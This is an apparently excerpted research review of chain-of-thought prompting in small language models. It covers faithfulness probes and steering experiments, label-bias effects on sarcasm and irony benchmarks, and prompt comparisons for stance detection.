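In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposed several ways to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, such as cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

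Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined two of these tests with measurements from inside the models. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt included four solved examples, with the reasoning removed in the direct condition. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test items per task, first direct and then with CoT.

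| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 73.1 → 77.2 | 87.4 → 87.8 | 77.6 → 67.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 75.2 → 87.0 |
| Logic | 62.4 → 62.2 | 65.4 → 89.6 | 64.2 → 67.6 | 72.4 → 83.2 | 78.4 → 88.6 |
| Social | 78.6 → 81.2 | 89.8 → 88.6 | 85.8 → 85.4 | 88.0 → 86.6 | 87.0 → 86.4 |
| Sports | 67.2 → 76.4 | 77.8 → 89.0 | 66.4 → 74.2 | 69.8 → 81.0 | 79.6 → 87.0 |

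Reasoning improved accuracy in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It helped every model on sports and four of the five on logic, but made little difference on social judgements. The only large loss was 10.4 points, for the smallest Qwen model on anachronisms.

To check whether the answer existed before the chain, Cox and colleagues built a probe, a simple test that predicts a model's output from its internal state. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The team recorded them at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. Using 500 training items per task, they averaged the activations for items that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

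**probe direction = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"**

The more closely a new item's activations align with this direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The team measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" item scores higher than a random "no" item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

They also took 50 items that each model had answered correctly with CoT and tampered with the chains. In one test, they replaced the chain with dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the chain so that it implied the opposite answer. These are averages over the five models:

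| Task | Gain from CoT (points) | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social | −0.2 | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | +9.4 | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | +9.7 | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

On anachronisms and social judgements, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. The probe was weakest on logic, where reasoning helped most on average.

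The probe must have predicted most of Qwen 2.5 3B's wrong answers as well as its right ones, unless many of the wrong ones were unreadable outputs. The model got only 78.8% of the anachronism items right with CoT, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have disagreed with it about one time in five. The probe's AUC was 0.996, too high for that much disagreement.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but can abandon it when the written reasoning supports a different one. On anachronisms, a wrong reasoning chain changed 68% of the models' correct answers, while removing the chain changed only 7%.

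The test with dots probably makes reasoning look less important than it is. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logic with CoT and 72.4% without, so at least 13% of its correct CoT answers should have been wrong without reasoning. Yet none of the 50 answers in the dots test changed. The likely explanation, which Cox and colleagues mention, is that the prompt with dots still contained solved examples with full reasoning, while the direct prompt did not. The test also includes only items that the models got right with CoT, which is the opposite gap from the one in Shi and colleagues' sample.

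Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe direction affects the answer or only predicts it. They steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations at every token after the prompt. As a control, they made equally large changes in unrelated directions. Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers in every case, most clearly in the 7B and 9B models. Large unrelated changes could flip about half of the answers, as random guessing would on a yes-or-no question.

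The steered models explained their wrong answers in different ways. One accepted an implausible sports sentence about Lionel Messi and stated that he was a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the answer follows from a false premise in the chain. In other chains, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow. Qwen 2.5 1.5B worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that it was the newest of the three.

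In a random sample of 200 explanations sorted by GPT-5-mini, about 24% were confabulations, 20% had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 54% had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. So steering often produced muddled text instead of a coherent case for the wrong answer.

Steering also changed the activations at the tokens where the model gave its final answer, so it may have caused some flips by pushing the model directly towards one answer, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-OSS 20B, a larger model trained to reason, steering barely worked, and the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms. The results may therefore not apply to small models trained to reason before answering.

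### When the last line is wrong

A model that makes a mistake in its reasoning could in principle detect it before giving its final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave models finished reasoning chains for GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. In some chains the reasoning was wrong, in some the last line ("The answer is ...") was wrong, and in some both were. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B gave the correct answer, with 300 problems per cell.

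| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The last line affected the model's answer far more than the reasoning did. In a larger run with 500 problems, the model repeated the wrong last line 63% of the time despite the correct reasoning above it. The rate was 69% when the model had written that reasoning itself, and 76% in a separate test on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words. In one setup, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end, but 2% of the time when it came before the question. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always ignored the wrong last line and got 94% of the problems right.

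This affects how researchers should interpret tests that add mistakes to a chain. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the chain, the 3B model's accuracy fell by 76 points. With the answer statement removed, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only four points. Most of the original drop therefore came from changing the stated answer. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by using wrong chains that never stated the answer they implied.

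The results give mixed support to the toy calculation. Mistakes in the middle did little harm when the last line was correct, so a misreading need not lead to a wrong answer. But a model normally writes the last line itself, based on the earlier steps, so a correct conclusion is less likely after wrong reasoning. Once a small model has written a wrong conclusion, it will often repeat it. In the electric-cycle chain, the model had already written that the post conflicted with the ban, so it would have had to contradict its previous sentence to recover.

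Garcia also tested whether answers were determined early in the chain by stopping the models after each step and asking for an immediate answer. After the first step, Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 3.5% as many problems as it did with the full chain, and the 7B model solved 4.1% as many. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 27% after three and 56% with the full chain.

That is strong evidence that the models' answers weren't fixed early on maths problems, which they could rarely solve without working through them. It is also consistent with the weak probe results on logic problems. But the measure counts only correct answers, so some wrong answers may still have been fixed from the start.

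### Misread, or made up to fit?

It is often impossible to tell from a chain's text which account is right. Both chains that Shi and colleagues print contain a false premise and an answer that follows from it, which matches Cox and colleagues' definition of confabulation. The model may have misread "support" and reasoned from that to "against", or it may have already favoured "against" and then produced a reading of "support" that fitted.

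Shi and colleagues chose 400 items that the model had answered correctly without reasoning. If the model had fixed those answers in advance and used the chains only to justify them, its CoT answers would have been correct too. The errors therefore more likely came from a misreading. In addition, 68% of anachronism answers changed after a wrong chain, which shows that faulty reasoning can override a correct answer.

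Post-hoc reasoning could still explain some broken items if the instruction to reason changes which answer the model leans toward before it writes anything. Something like this may have happened to Qwen 2.5 1.5B on anachronisms. CoT lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, yet the probe predicted its final answers with an AUC of 0.988 before the reasoning began. The probe should have done worse if the chains had overturned many correct initial answers. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to have arisen before the chain, unless it came from unreadable outputs, which the probe scores would not include.

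Post-hoc reasoning is also a simple explanation for correct answers with flawed chains. In Advani's example, a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and getting 12. The multiplier and the product are both wrong (80 times 0.2 is 16), but the final answer is right. Two mistakes are unlikely to cancel out like this by chance, so the answer probably didn't come from the written calculation. Over-reading can explain a correct answer only when the misread passage didn't affect the answer. But post-hoc reasoning can't explain why CoT improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic by 24 points, because a chain that only justifies an existing answer can't correct it.

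Probing the trained Qwen1.5 model on its broken items would help to separate the two accounts. If its activations just before the chain predicted the correct label, the reasoning must have changed a correct answer, and the first false sentence would be the likely cause. If they already predicted the wrong label, the wrong answer probably caused the misreading.

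## Topic, sentiment and sarcasm labels from four small models

The Qwen1.5 models share a developer and a training recipe, so another company's small model might respond differently to the same prompts. *TextReasoningBench* compares four models from four developers on English texts: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. It classes all four as small, although OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, which may exceed 10 billion parameters.

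The models had no extra training, and the prompts contained no solved examples. The direct prompt was a request for exactly one label from a list, and the CoT prompt added "Let's think step by step". Each model ran five times on each task at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. Each response could have up to 512 tokens.

Two of the tasks, which the researchers call objective, are fairly factual: sorting news items into four topics and sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person or a place. The other three, which they call subjective, are labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, detecting irony in tweets and detecting sarcasm in tweets. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, first for direct answers and then for CoT.

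| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 82.8 → 86.7 | 78.3 → 83.9 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 74.3 → 77.9 |
| Question type | 85.4 → 84.0 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 67.4 → 61.5 |
| Film sentiment | 92.8 → 93.3 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 91.0 → 91.1 |
| Irony | 66.7 → 65.9 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 40.4 → 60.1 |
| Sarcasm | 51.7 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 53.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 28.6 → 47.3 |

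Reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.5 points over the 20 comparisons. That average depends on four of them, the irony and sarcasm scores of Qwen and Gemma. In the other 16, reasoning lowered the score by an average of 2.0 points.

The benchmark's own text gives relative changes, which look larger than changes in percentage points. For example, it lists Llama's 9.9-point loss on sarcasm as a 16.0% drop.

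### News topics and question types

CoT made all four models more accurate at labeling news articles and less accurate at labeling questions. The news results may rest on far fewer than the 7,600 test articles the benchmark lists. The benchmark also describes the set as a subset, and many of the accuracy figures are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 articles. If switching prompts changed whether a model was right on 15% of those, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.7 points. Qwen's gain of 5.6 points is more than three times that, but Llama's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

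Step-by-step reasoning hurt question-type classification mostly in the rare categories. Llama's accuracy dropped by 5.8 points and its macro-F1 by 11.4, which can only happen if the model did especially badly on types with few questions. Qwen and Gemma show the same pattern.

Some of the mistakes look like disagreements about where one category ends and another begins. The dataset labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", and one model chose that label when it answered directly. After reasoning, it chose "description", which is a sensible reading of what the person asking wants to know.

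Solved examples can teach a model such conventions, and adding four to the prompt reversed both results for Qwen. On question types, CoT went from 5.9 points behind direct answers to 7.6 points ahead. On news, it went from 5.6 points ahead to 1.1 behind. So neither result is much evidence about whether reasoning generally helps with classifying topics or question types.

### Why reasoning helped Gemma and hurt Llama on sarcasm

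The sarcasm scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common sarcasm is in the test set. The set, described in *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022), has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. Always answering "not sarcastic" would give an accuracy of 85.7% and a macro-F1 of 46.2%.

No small model reached that accuracy with direct answers or with CoT. The closest was Llama, at 77.5% with direct answers, and the four CoT scores ranged from 50.1% to 58.6%. On macro-F1, Gemma and Qwen scored well below the constant label with direct answers, and CoT raised Gemma to about one point above it.

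Gemma's accuracy on sarcasm was 28.6% when it answered directly. A model that couldn't recognise sarcasm would get about 50% by guessing, so Gemma must have been strongly biased towards the wrong label.

A confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each label to items of each true class, would show this preference directly. The benchmark doesn't include any. But with two labels and known class sizes, they can be worked out from the published scores. If *s* is the number of sarcastic texts the model catches and *f* is the number of other texts it wrongly calls sarcastic, then:

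**accuracy = (*s* + 1,200 − *f*) / 1,400**

**macro-F1 = *s* / (*s* + *f* + 200) + (1,200 − *f*) / (2,600 − *s* − *f*)**

Gemma's direct scores fit *s* = 200 and *f* = 1,000. Gemma identified every sarcastic text because it called 1,200 of the 1,400 texts sarcastic. The next table gives the same estimates for all four models, with direct answers first, assuming that every output contained a readable label. The last column is the average of a model's accuracy on sarcastic texts and on the others, which is the accuracy it would have if the two classes were equally common.

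| Model | Sarcastic texts caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 1,200) | Accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 192 → 191 | 615 → 608 | 72% → 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 198 → 169 | 949 → 549 | 60% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 → 192 | 212 → 605 | 65% → 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 200 → 189 | 1,000 → 687 | 58% → 69% |

When the models answered directly, they used the sarcastic label at very different rates, with Llama applying it to 22% of the texts and Gemma to 86%. With CoT, all four applied it to between 51% and 63%, which is still about four times the true share. Reasoning made Gemma and Qwen use the label less often, which raised their macro-F1 because most of the texts are not sarcastic. It made Llama use the label more often, which lowered its macro-F1.

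Llama's drop in accuracy therefore depends on the mix of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts. CoT roughly doubled the number of sarcastic texts it caught but also added almost 400 false alarms. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, CoT would have raised its accuracy by about seven points on a set with equal classes.

The irony results fit this account less well. *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018) gives the class sizes as 311 ironic tweets and 473 others. Gemma's direct scores again imply that it called over 90% of the tweets ironic. But here Llama still does worse with CoT when the two classes are weighted equally. Its direct answers would score about 70%, and its CoT answers would score at most 68%, even if they had identified every ironic tweet.

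### A shifted preference or a better reading?

Suppose a model internally rates how sarcastic each text is, and labels a text sarcastic when the rating passes some cut-off. If the cut-off is far too low, raising it will improve the model's scores, although the model is no better at telling the texts apart. This can happen to accuracy even when half the texts are sarcastic, because a model that labels every text sarcastic gets 50% however good its internal ratings are.

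To separate the two, we can check how well the model ranks texts by the probability it gives each label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) did this for a different task, deciding whether a text is safe or unsafe, and used AUC to measure how well the model ranked unsafe texts above safe ones. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and no extra training, reasoning raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8%, but it made the model worse at telling safe and unsafe texts apart, with AUC falling from 0.801 to 0.733.

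That shows a shift in preference alone can produce an 11-point gain. It's unclear whether this happened on sarcasm, because *TextReasoningBench* has no label probabilities. A simple test would be to adjust the cut-off for direct answers until they label as many texts sarcastic as CoT does. If CoT still correctly labeled more of the sarcastic texts, it would be better at distinguishing them from the rest.

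It is not unusual for small models to strongly favor one label. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text. Two of them, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, labeled every sample sarcastic, while two with more than 70 billion gave more balanced labels.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove such preferences either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours an option because of its position in the prompt. With CoT, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction for Qwen3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14.

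The sarcasm labels also limit what any model can achieve. The writers labelled their own texts because, as Abu Farha and colleagues explain, outside readers may miss what a writer intended. A model may miss it for the same reason. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, print six posts on which their system disagreed with the dataset's labels, along with a human reader's verdict on each. One of the posts, labelled ironic, reads in full "Would they take it back?" The reader agreed with the dataset on two posts, with the system on two, and was unsure about the other two.

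A correct label also doesn't prove that a model understood the irony. *TextReasoningBench* includes the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as an example where the direct answer was wrong and CoT gave the correct label, "ironic". When Yi and colleagues asked their system, built on the older GPT-3.5, to restate the same tweet without irony, it returned the sentence unchanged. The tweet's writer said it meant that people should worry about themselves instead of other people's trousers.

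### Voting, tree search and longer reasoning

A single reasoning chain sampled at a temperature of 0.9 may go wrong by chance. The benchmark includes several methods that use more computation to avoid this.

**Majority voting** samples several reasoning chains for the same text and takes the most common label. On question types, it reversed much of the loss from step-by-step reasoning. Llama's score rose from 71.5% with one chain to 82.9%, level with its direct answers. Much of the loss therefore came from random errors in individual chains, which the high temperature probably made worse.

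Voting can't correct an error that most chains share, and it makes a consistent preference stronger. If a model calls a text sarcastic in 57% of its chains, a majority of five chains will do so 63% of the time. With one chain, Gemma called about 57% of the non-sarcastic texts sarcastic. Voting raised this to about 70%, and Gemma's macro-F1 fell from 47.3% to 38.3%. Qwen's rate with one chain was below half, at 46%, and voting reduced it to 33%, which raised its macro-F1 from 53.0% to 61.2%.

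**Tree search** has the model write several possible next steps, score them and continue from the best ones. It produced the largest gains and the largest losses among the small models. Qwen's sarcasm score rose from 32.0% with direct answers to 67.7%, the best of any small model, but its score on question types fell from 81.8% to 54.1%. GPT-4o-mini's score on news fell from 82.8% to 48.0%. In one example, tree search changed the label of an item about wireless broadband in an Indian state from "science and technology" to "world".

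Even Qwen's success on sarcasm came with a large drop in how often it used the label, from 1,147 texts to about 326. It also caught fewer of the 200 sarcastic texts, about 125 instead of 198. Its accuracy of 80.3% was still lower than it would have been if it had always answered "not sarcastic".

**Long reasoning** lets a model write up to 2,048 tokens and reconsider its earlier steps. Qwen, the only small model tested this way, averaged 80.70% accuracy, about 14 points above the 66.4% for its direct answers. The researchers conclude that the benefit for small models is limited, but they compare 80.70% with 80.44%, which is Qwen's average with voting. The comparison with ordinary CoT is less clear because long reasoning had four times the token limit. Some of its advantage could come from ordinary CoT chains being cut off, and the benchmark doesn't report truncation rates.

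The table compares the methods' results for Qwen, averaged over the five tasks. Token counts include the prompt, and the last column shows the extra tokens per run divided by the points gained over direct answers.

| Method | Average macro-F1 | Tokens, as a multiple of direct | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.8% | 1 | – |
| CoT | 73.9% | 1.7 | 6,000 |
| Long reasoning | 78.3% | 3.9 | 16,000 |
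| Majority voting | 78.0% | 8.1 | 42,000 |
| Tree search | 69.4% | 30 | 590,000 |

Long reasoning performed as well as voting with about half the compute. CoT's eight-point gain came entirely from irony and sarcasm. On the other three tasks, it used more tokens and lowered Qwen's average by 0.8 points. If the gains on irony and sarcasm came mainly from correcting a bias toward one label, adjusting the cut-off might achieve a similar gain without any reasoning tokens.

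CoT also increased Qwen's token use by less than Llama's or Gemma's. On sarcasm, CoT used about 1.5 times as many tokens as direct answers for GPT-4o-mini, 4 times as many for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 22 for Gemma. These multiples are rough because the published totals don't always add up. For example, Gemma's CoT total works out at about 940 tokens per text, more than a short prompt and a 512-token response can contain.

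The researchers also divide each macro-F1 score by the tokens used, and direct answers score higher in 18 of 20 cases. Reasoning has almost no chance of scoring higher on this measure. A chain that uses ten times as many tokens would need ten times the macro-F1 to tie, which is impossible when direct answers already score above 10%. The number of extra tokens needed for each added point of macro-F1 is more useful to someone deciding whether to use reasoning.

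### Is reasoning better suited to subjective tasks?

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks. CoT raised the score in 7 of the 12 subjective comparisons, but three of those gains were under half a point. The other four gains were in the irony and sarcasm scores of Qwen and Gemma, the two models that had labeled nearly everything ironic or sarcastic.

Llama is the clearest counterexample, because all five reasoning methods the benchmark includes for it scored lower than direct answers on both irony and sarcasm. The researchers also class film sentiment as subjective, and CoT changed those scores by less than 2.5 points for every model. News, an objective task, was the only one on which CoT helped all four models.

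The same study also tested five large models, whose scores changed less with CoT. Their changes ranged from −4.6 to +6.9 points and averaged +0.5, while the small models' changes ranged from −11.4 to +22.1. CoT raised question-labelling scores for four of the five large models but lowered irony scores for three.

On sarcasm, CoT helped DeepSeek-V3.2 most, raising its macro-F1 from 53.7%, the lowest direct score of the five models, to 60.6%. GPT-5.2 had the highest direct score, 75.0%, and gained 0.3 points. Its direct accuracy was 82.8%, so even the strongest model in the study needed a more elaborate method than ordinary CoT to beat always answering "not sarcastic".

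## Stance detection, where prompted reasoning often helps

A post can express a stance on something it never mentions. Suppose the target is a third runway at a city's airport, and this post appears before a local election: "Osei is the only candidate fighting for people under the flight path. She has my vote." Most readers would conclude that the writer opposes the runway, although the post only praises a candidate.

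*SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) rates seven features that make a stance hard to infer, each from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The ratings below are invented for the runway post.

| Feature | In the runway post | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed target | The post never mentions the runway | 4 |
| Different subject | It is about an election | 3 |
| Indirect expression | Praise for Osei implies opposition to the runway | 3 |
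| Background knowledge | A new runway brings more planes over homes | 2 |
| Missing conversation | The post makes sense on its own | 0 |
| Disputable label | Some readers would choose "neutral" | 2 |
| Sentiment at odds with stance | The tone is positive but the stance is negative | 3 |

They combine the ratings into one score between 0 and 1:

**complexity = 0.65 × (average rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)**

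The runway post scores 0.74, which puts it in their hardest group (0.70 and above). They tested GPT and DeepSeek models on two English datasets. On posts that took a side, accuracy was 75.5% in the easiest group and 32.3% in the hardest. Many errors in the hardest group were missed stances. Of 87 tweets in that group that opposed their target, 68 got the label "none", the equivalent of neutral.

A direct answer to the runway post could easily make the same mistake. Written reasoning can supply the missing link:

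| | Output |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | neutral |
| Chain-of-thought | The writer backs Osei because she defends people under the flight path. A third runway would send more planes over them. The writer therefore probably opposes the runway. Final answer: oppose |

The same kind of reasoning can also lead a model to infer more than the text supports. If the post had said only "Osei has my vote", the writer might support her for other reasons, and "neutral" would be the safer label. A model that reasons from Osei's position on the runway might still label the post "oppose".

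### Early results with ChatGPT

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Chain-of-thought with ChatGPT for Stance Detection on Social Media*, were the first to claim that CoT improves stance detection. Their CoT prompt included one solved example with an explanation. It raised ChatGPT's F1 from 62.3% to 68.9% on VAST, a dataset with many different targets, but changed the scores on four other targets by only −0.3 to +2.2 points.

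Gatto, Sharif and Preum (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Embeddings for Stance Detection on Social Media*, described a failure they called implicit stance confusion, where a model doesn't recognise an indirect reference to the target. In their example, a tweet supports Donald Trump without naming him, and to recognise this a reader has to know that his supporters were spreading claims of voter fraud.

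CoT did not solve this problem. Gatto and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the tweets and ChatGPT's reasoning, and it corrected 175 of ChatGPT's CoT answers on one dataset, including 131 where ChatGPT had wrongly chosen "neutral". On tweets about Joe Biden, ChatGPT often made the opposite error by treating mentions of other Democrats as a stance on Biden, and its F1 fell from 62.0% with direct answers to 50.6% with CoT.

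### Gains in small models

More recent studies include small models, and most of their results favour reasoning. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models Weibo posts without naming a target, so the models had to find each target and then decide the writer's stance on it.

| Model | Stance F1, direct | Stance F1, CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 |
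| GLM4 9B | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (much larger) | 70.6 | 71.1 |

Only the Qwen model's gain is clearly more than a small fluctuation. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the study scored stance only where a model had found the right target. CoT made the models better at finding targets, so the two columns probably cover different sets of posts, and the extra posts could be easier or harder than the rest.

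The dataset may also understate the benefit of reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B, GLM4 9B and Llama 3 8B first labeled the posts, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which at least two of the three agreed. People then checked the labels. This process probably removed many posts that small models find difficult.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*. They tested five methods on 14 subtasks, using 15 models with 7 billion to more than 72 billion parameters. Thirteen subtasks have one target each, and the other, VAST, has many. The table gives average F1 in percent for the three small models.

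| Method | How it works | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks for a label only | 45.5 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Auto-CoT | Shows several solved examples with model-written reasoning, then asks for step-by-step reasoning | 73.8 | 68.6 | 58.5 |
| StSQA | Shows one solved example, then asks for a reason and a label | 63.8 | 66.6 | 60.1 |
| COLA | Three "experts" analyse the post, three debaters each argue for a label, and a judge decides | 62.5 | 63.8 | 55.8 |
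| MPRF | Scores and revises four lines of reasoning, then takes a weighted vote | 60.7 | 56.7* | 19.7* |

*Average over the subtasks that the model completed: 11 of 14 for Qwen and 9 of 14 for DeepSeek-R1.

The two methods with solved examples came first and second for all three models. COLA, the debate method, takes about seven model calls per post but did worse than StSQA, which takes one. DeepSeek-R1 7B, which was trained to reason on a larger model's output, did worse than the ordinary Qwen model with every method, so training a small model to reason doesn't guarantee better stance detection.

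Auto-CoT's advantage over direct answers also shrank as the Qwen 2.5 models grew, from 14.0 points at 7B to 11.2 at 14B, 10.1 at 32B and 4.6 at 72B. This pattern is the reverse of the 2022 finding that only very large models benefit from reasoning.

The effect of Auto-CoT varies widely between targets, so testing a single target can give a misleading estimate of the average benefit. For Llama 3.1 8B, Auto-CoT added 9.4 points on Hillary Clinton and 49.9 on stay-at-home orders during the Covid-19 pandemic. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points on climate change to a gain of 30.1 on Anthony Fauci, the American public health official.

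Some of the largest gains came where direct answers were very poor. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.7% on school closures when answering directly. A model could get that score by giving every tweet the same label, if that label were right for about 26% of them. As with the sarcasm scores, much of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to use all three labels rather than from better inference about what writers mean.

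### What else changed in the prompt

Dai and colleagues used a direct prompt with no solved examples and told the model not to explain, add words or use punctuation. Auto-CoT drops those restrictions and adds examples and reasoning, so the difference between the two scores measures the combined effect of all these changes.

Results from another study suggest that the direct prompt itself was a large part of the problem. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested two of the same models on the same collection of Covid-19 tweets. Here are the average macro-F1 scores over its four targets:

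| Model | Direct, Dai and colleagues | Direct, Nguyen and Kim | Auto-CoT, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

With the higher direct scores as the baseline, Auto-CoT's advantage falls from 43 points to about 5 for Llama, and from 20 to about 2 for Qwen. These figures are rough because the two teams may have used different subsets of the tweets, but that is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap between two direct scores for the same model.

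An older study, Cruickshank and Ng's *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023), comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Cruickshank and Ng started with a prompt that only requested a label, then added a definition of stance, and then added the target and a note that the text came from social media. They extended this last prompt in two separate ways, one adding solved examples without reasoning and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

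Six of the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and each ran on six datasets. Reasoning raised F1 by an average of 0.9 points over the direct prompt that included the definition and target. It helped in 21 of the 36 comparisons, hurt in 11 and made no difference in four. Solved examples without reasoning raised F1 by 5.0 points.

The effect of reasoning depended heavily on the model. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 1 to 14 points lower with reasoning on all six datasets, while the 3-billion-parameter Flan-Alpaca improved on five and tied on the sixth. The small average effect may not apply to newer models, because these models were weak by current standards. Their average F1 with the direct prompt was 31%, roughly what guessing would give.

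*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), a later study that included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, suggests the same thing. In preliminary tests, CoT and a direct prompt that gave the definition and target produced similar results. The researchers chose the direct prompt because it was much faster.

Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) compared solved examples with and without reasoning in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*. The models had to identify the stance toward debt, earnings per share or sales in sentences from two companies' annual reports and earnings calls. Adding reasoning to the solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points. The team varied the background information about the company separately, so that information doesn't account for the gain.

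None of the four models counts as small. Three have between 24 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gained the most, which is weak evidence that smaller models might benefit too.

Reasoning in an example can also teach the model how the dataset assigns labels. One company reported that its debt had fallen from 65.1% to 59.0% of its capital. The correct label was "positive", because less debt is good news, but Llama 3.3 70B labeled it "neutral" on the grounds that the sentence only stated facts. An example that explains why falling debt counts as positive would help with such sentences even if the model wrote no reasoning itself.

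The table shows what else differed when each study added reasoning.

| Study | Other differences | Average change with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruickshank and Ng | Few: same definition, target and labels, no examples | +0.9 (models up to 7B) |
| Gyawali and colleagues | The examples also explain their labels | +4.2 (no small models) |
| Li and colleagues | The scored posts probably differ; the paper does not print the CoT prompt | +4.2 (Qwen 2.5 7B), +1.0 (GLM4 9B) |
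| Dai and colleagues | Auto-CoT adds examples and drops the ban on explaining | +8.6 to +28.3 (three small models) |

The gain is smallest in the comparison where the least changed besides reasoning, and largest where the most changed. The models and datasets also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of each gain came from reasoning, and it would be a mistake to credit the 28-point gain to reasoning alone.

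### Background information and the hardest posts

Background information about the target can change scores by as much as reasoning does. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*. A short, model-written description of the target raised macro-F1 by an average of 5.1 points on one set of tweets. Model-written background on the individual tweet lowered the average score on all four datasets, by 1.0 to 4.1 points.

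Nguyen and Kim found that adding extracts from Wikipedia usually lowered scores. On the Covid-19 tweets, macro-F1 fell by 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The models' answers tended to move towards the stance they attributed to the added text. Adding extracts still usually lowered scores with CoT prompts, even though these included an instruction not to adopt that stance.

Chain-of-thought reasoning may carry a similar risk. To explain how the runway relates to Osei's campaign, a model has to write its own background on the runway. If that background sounds favourable, the model might attribute that view to the writer. None of these studies tested this directly.

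Some posts may simply not contain enough information. Niu and Zhang tried 14 alternatives to a plain prompt on 187 of the most complex tweets. The plain prompt scored 58.3%, and none of the alternatives did better:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.3% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 58.3% |
| Plain prompt with Wikipedia extracts | 57.8% |
| Breaking the target into parts | 55.1% |
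| Asking the model to reconsider its answer | 50.8% |
| Solved examples | 47.1% |
| Debate | 47.1% |

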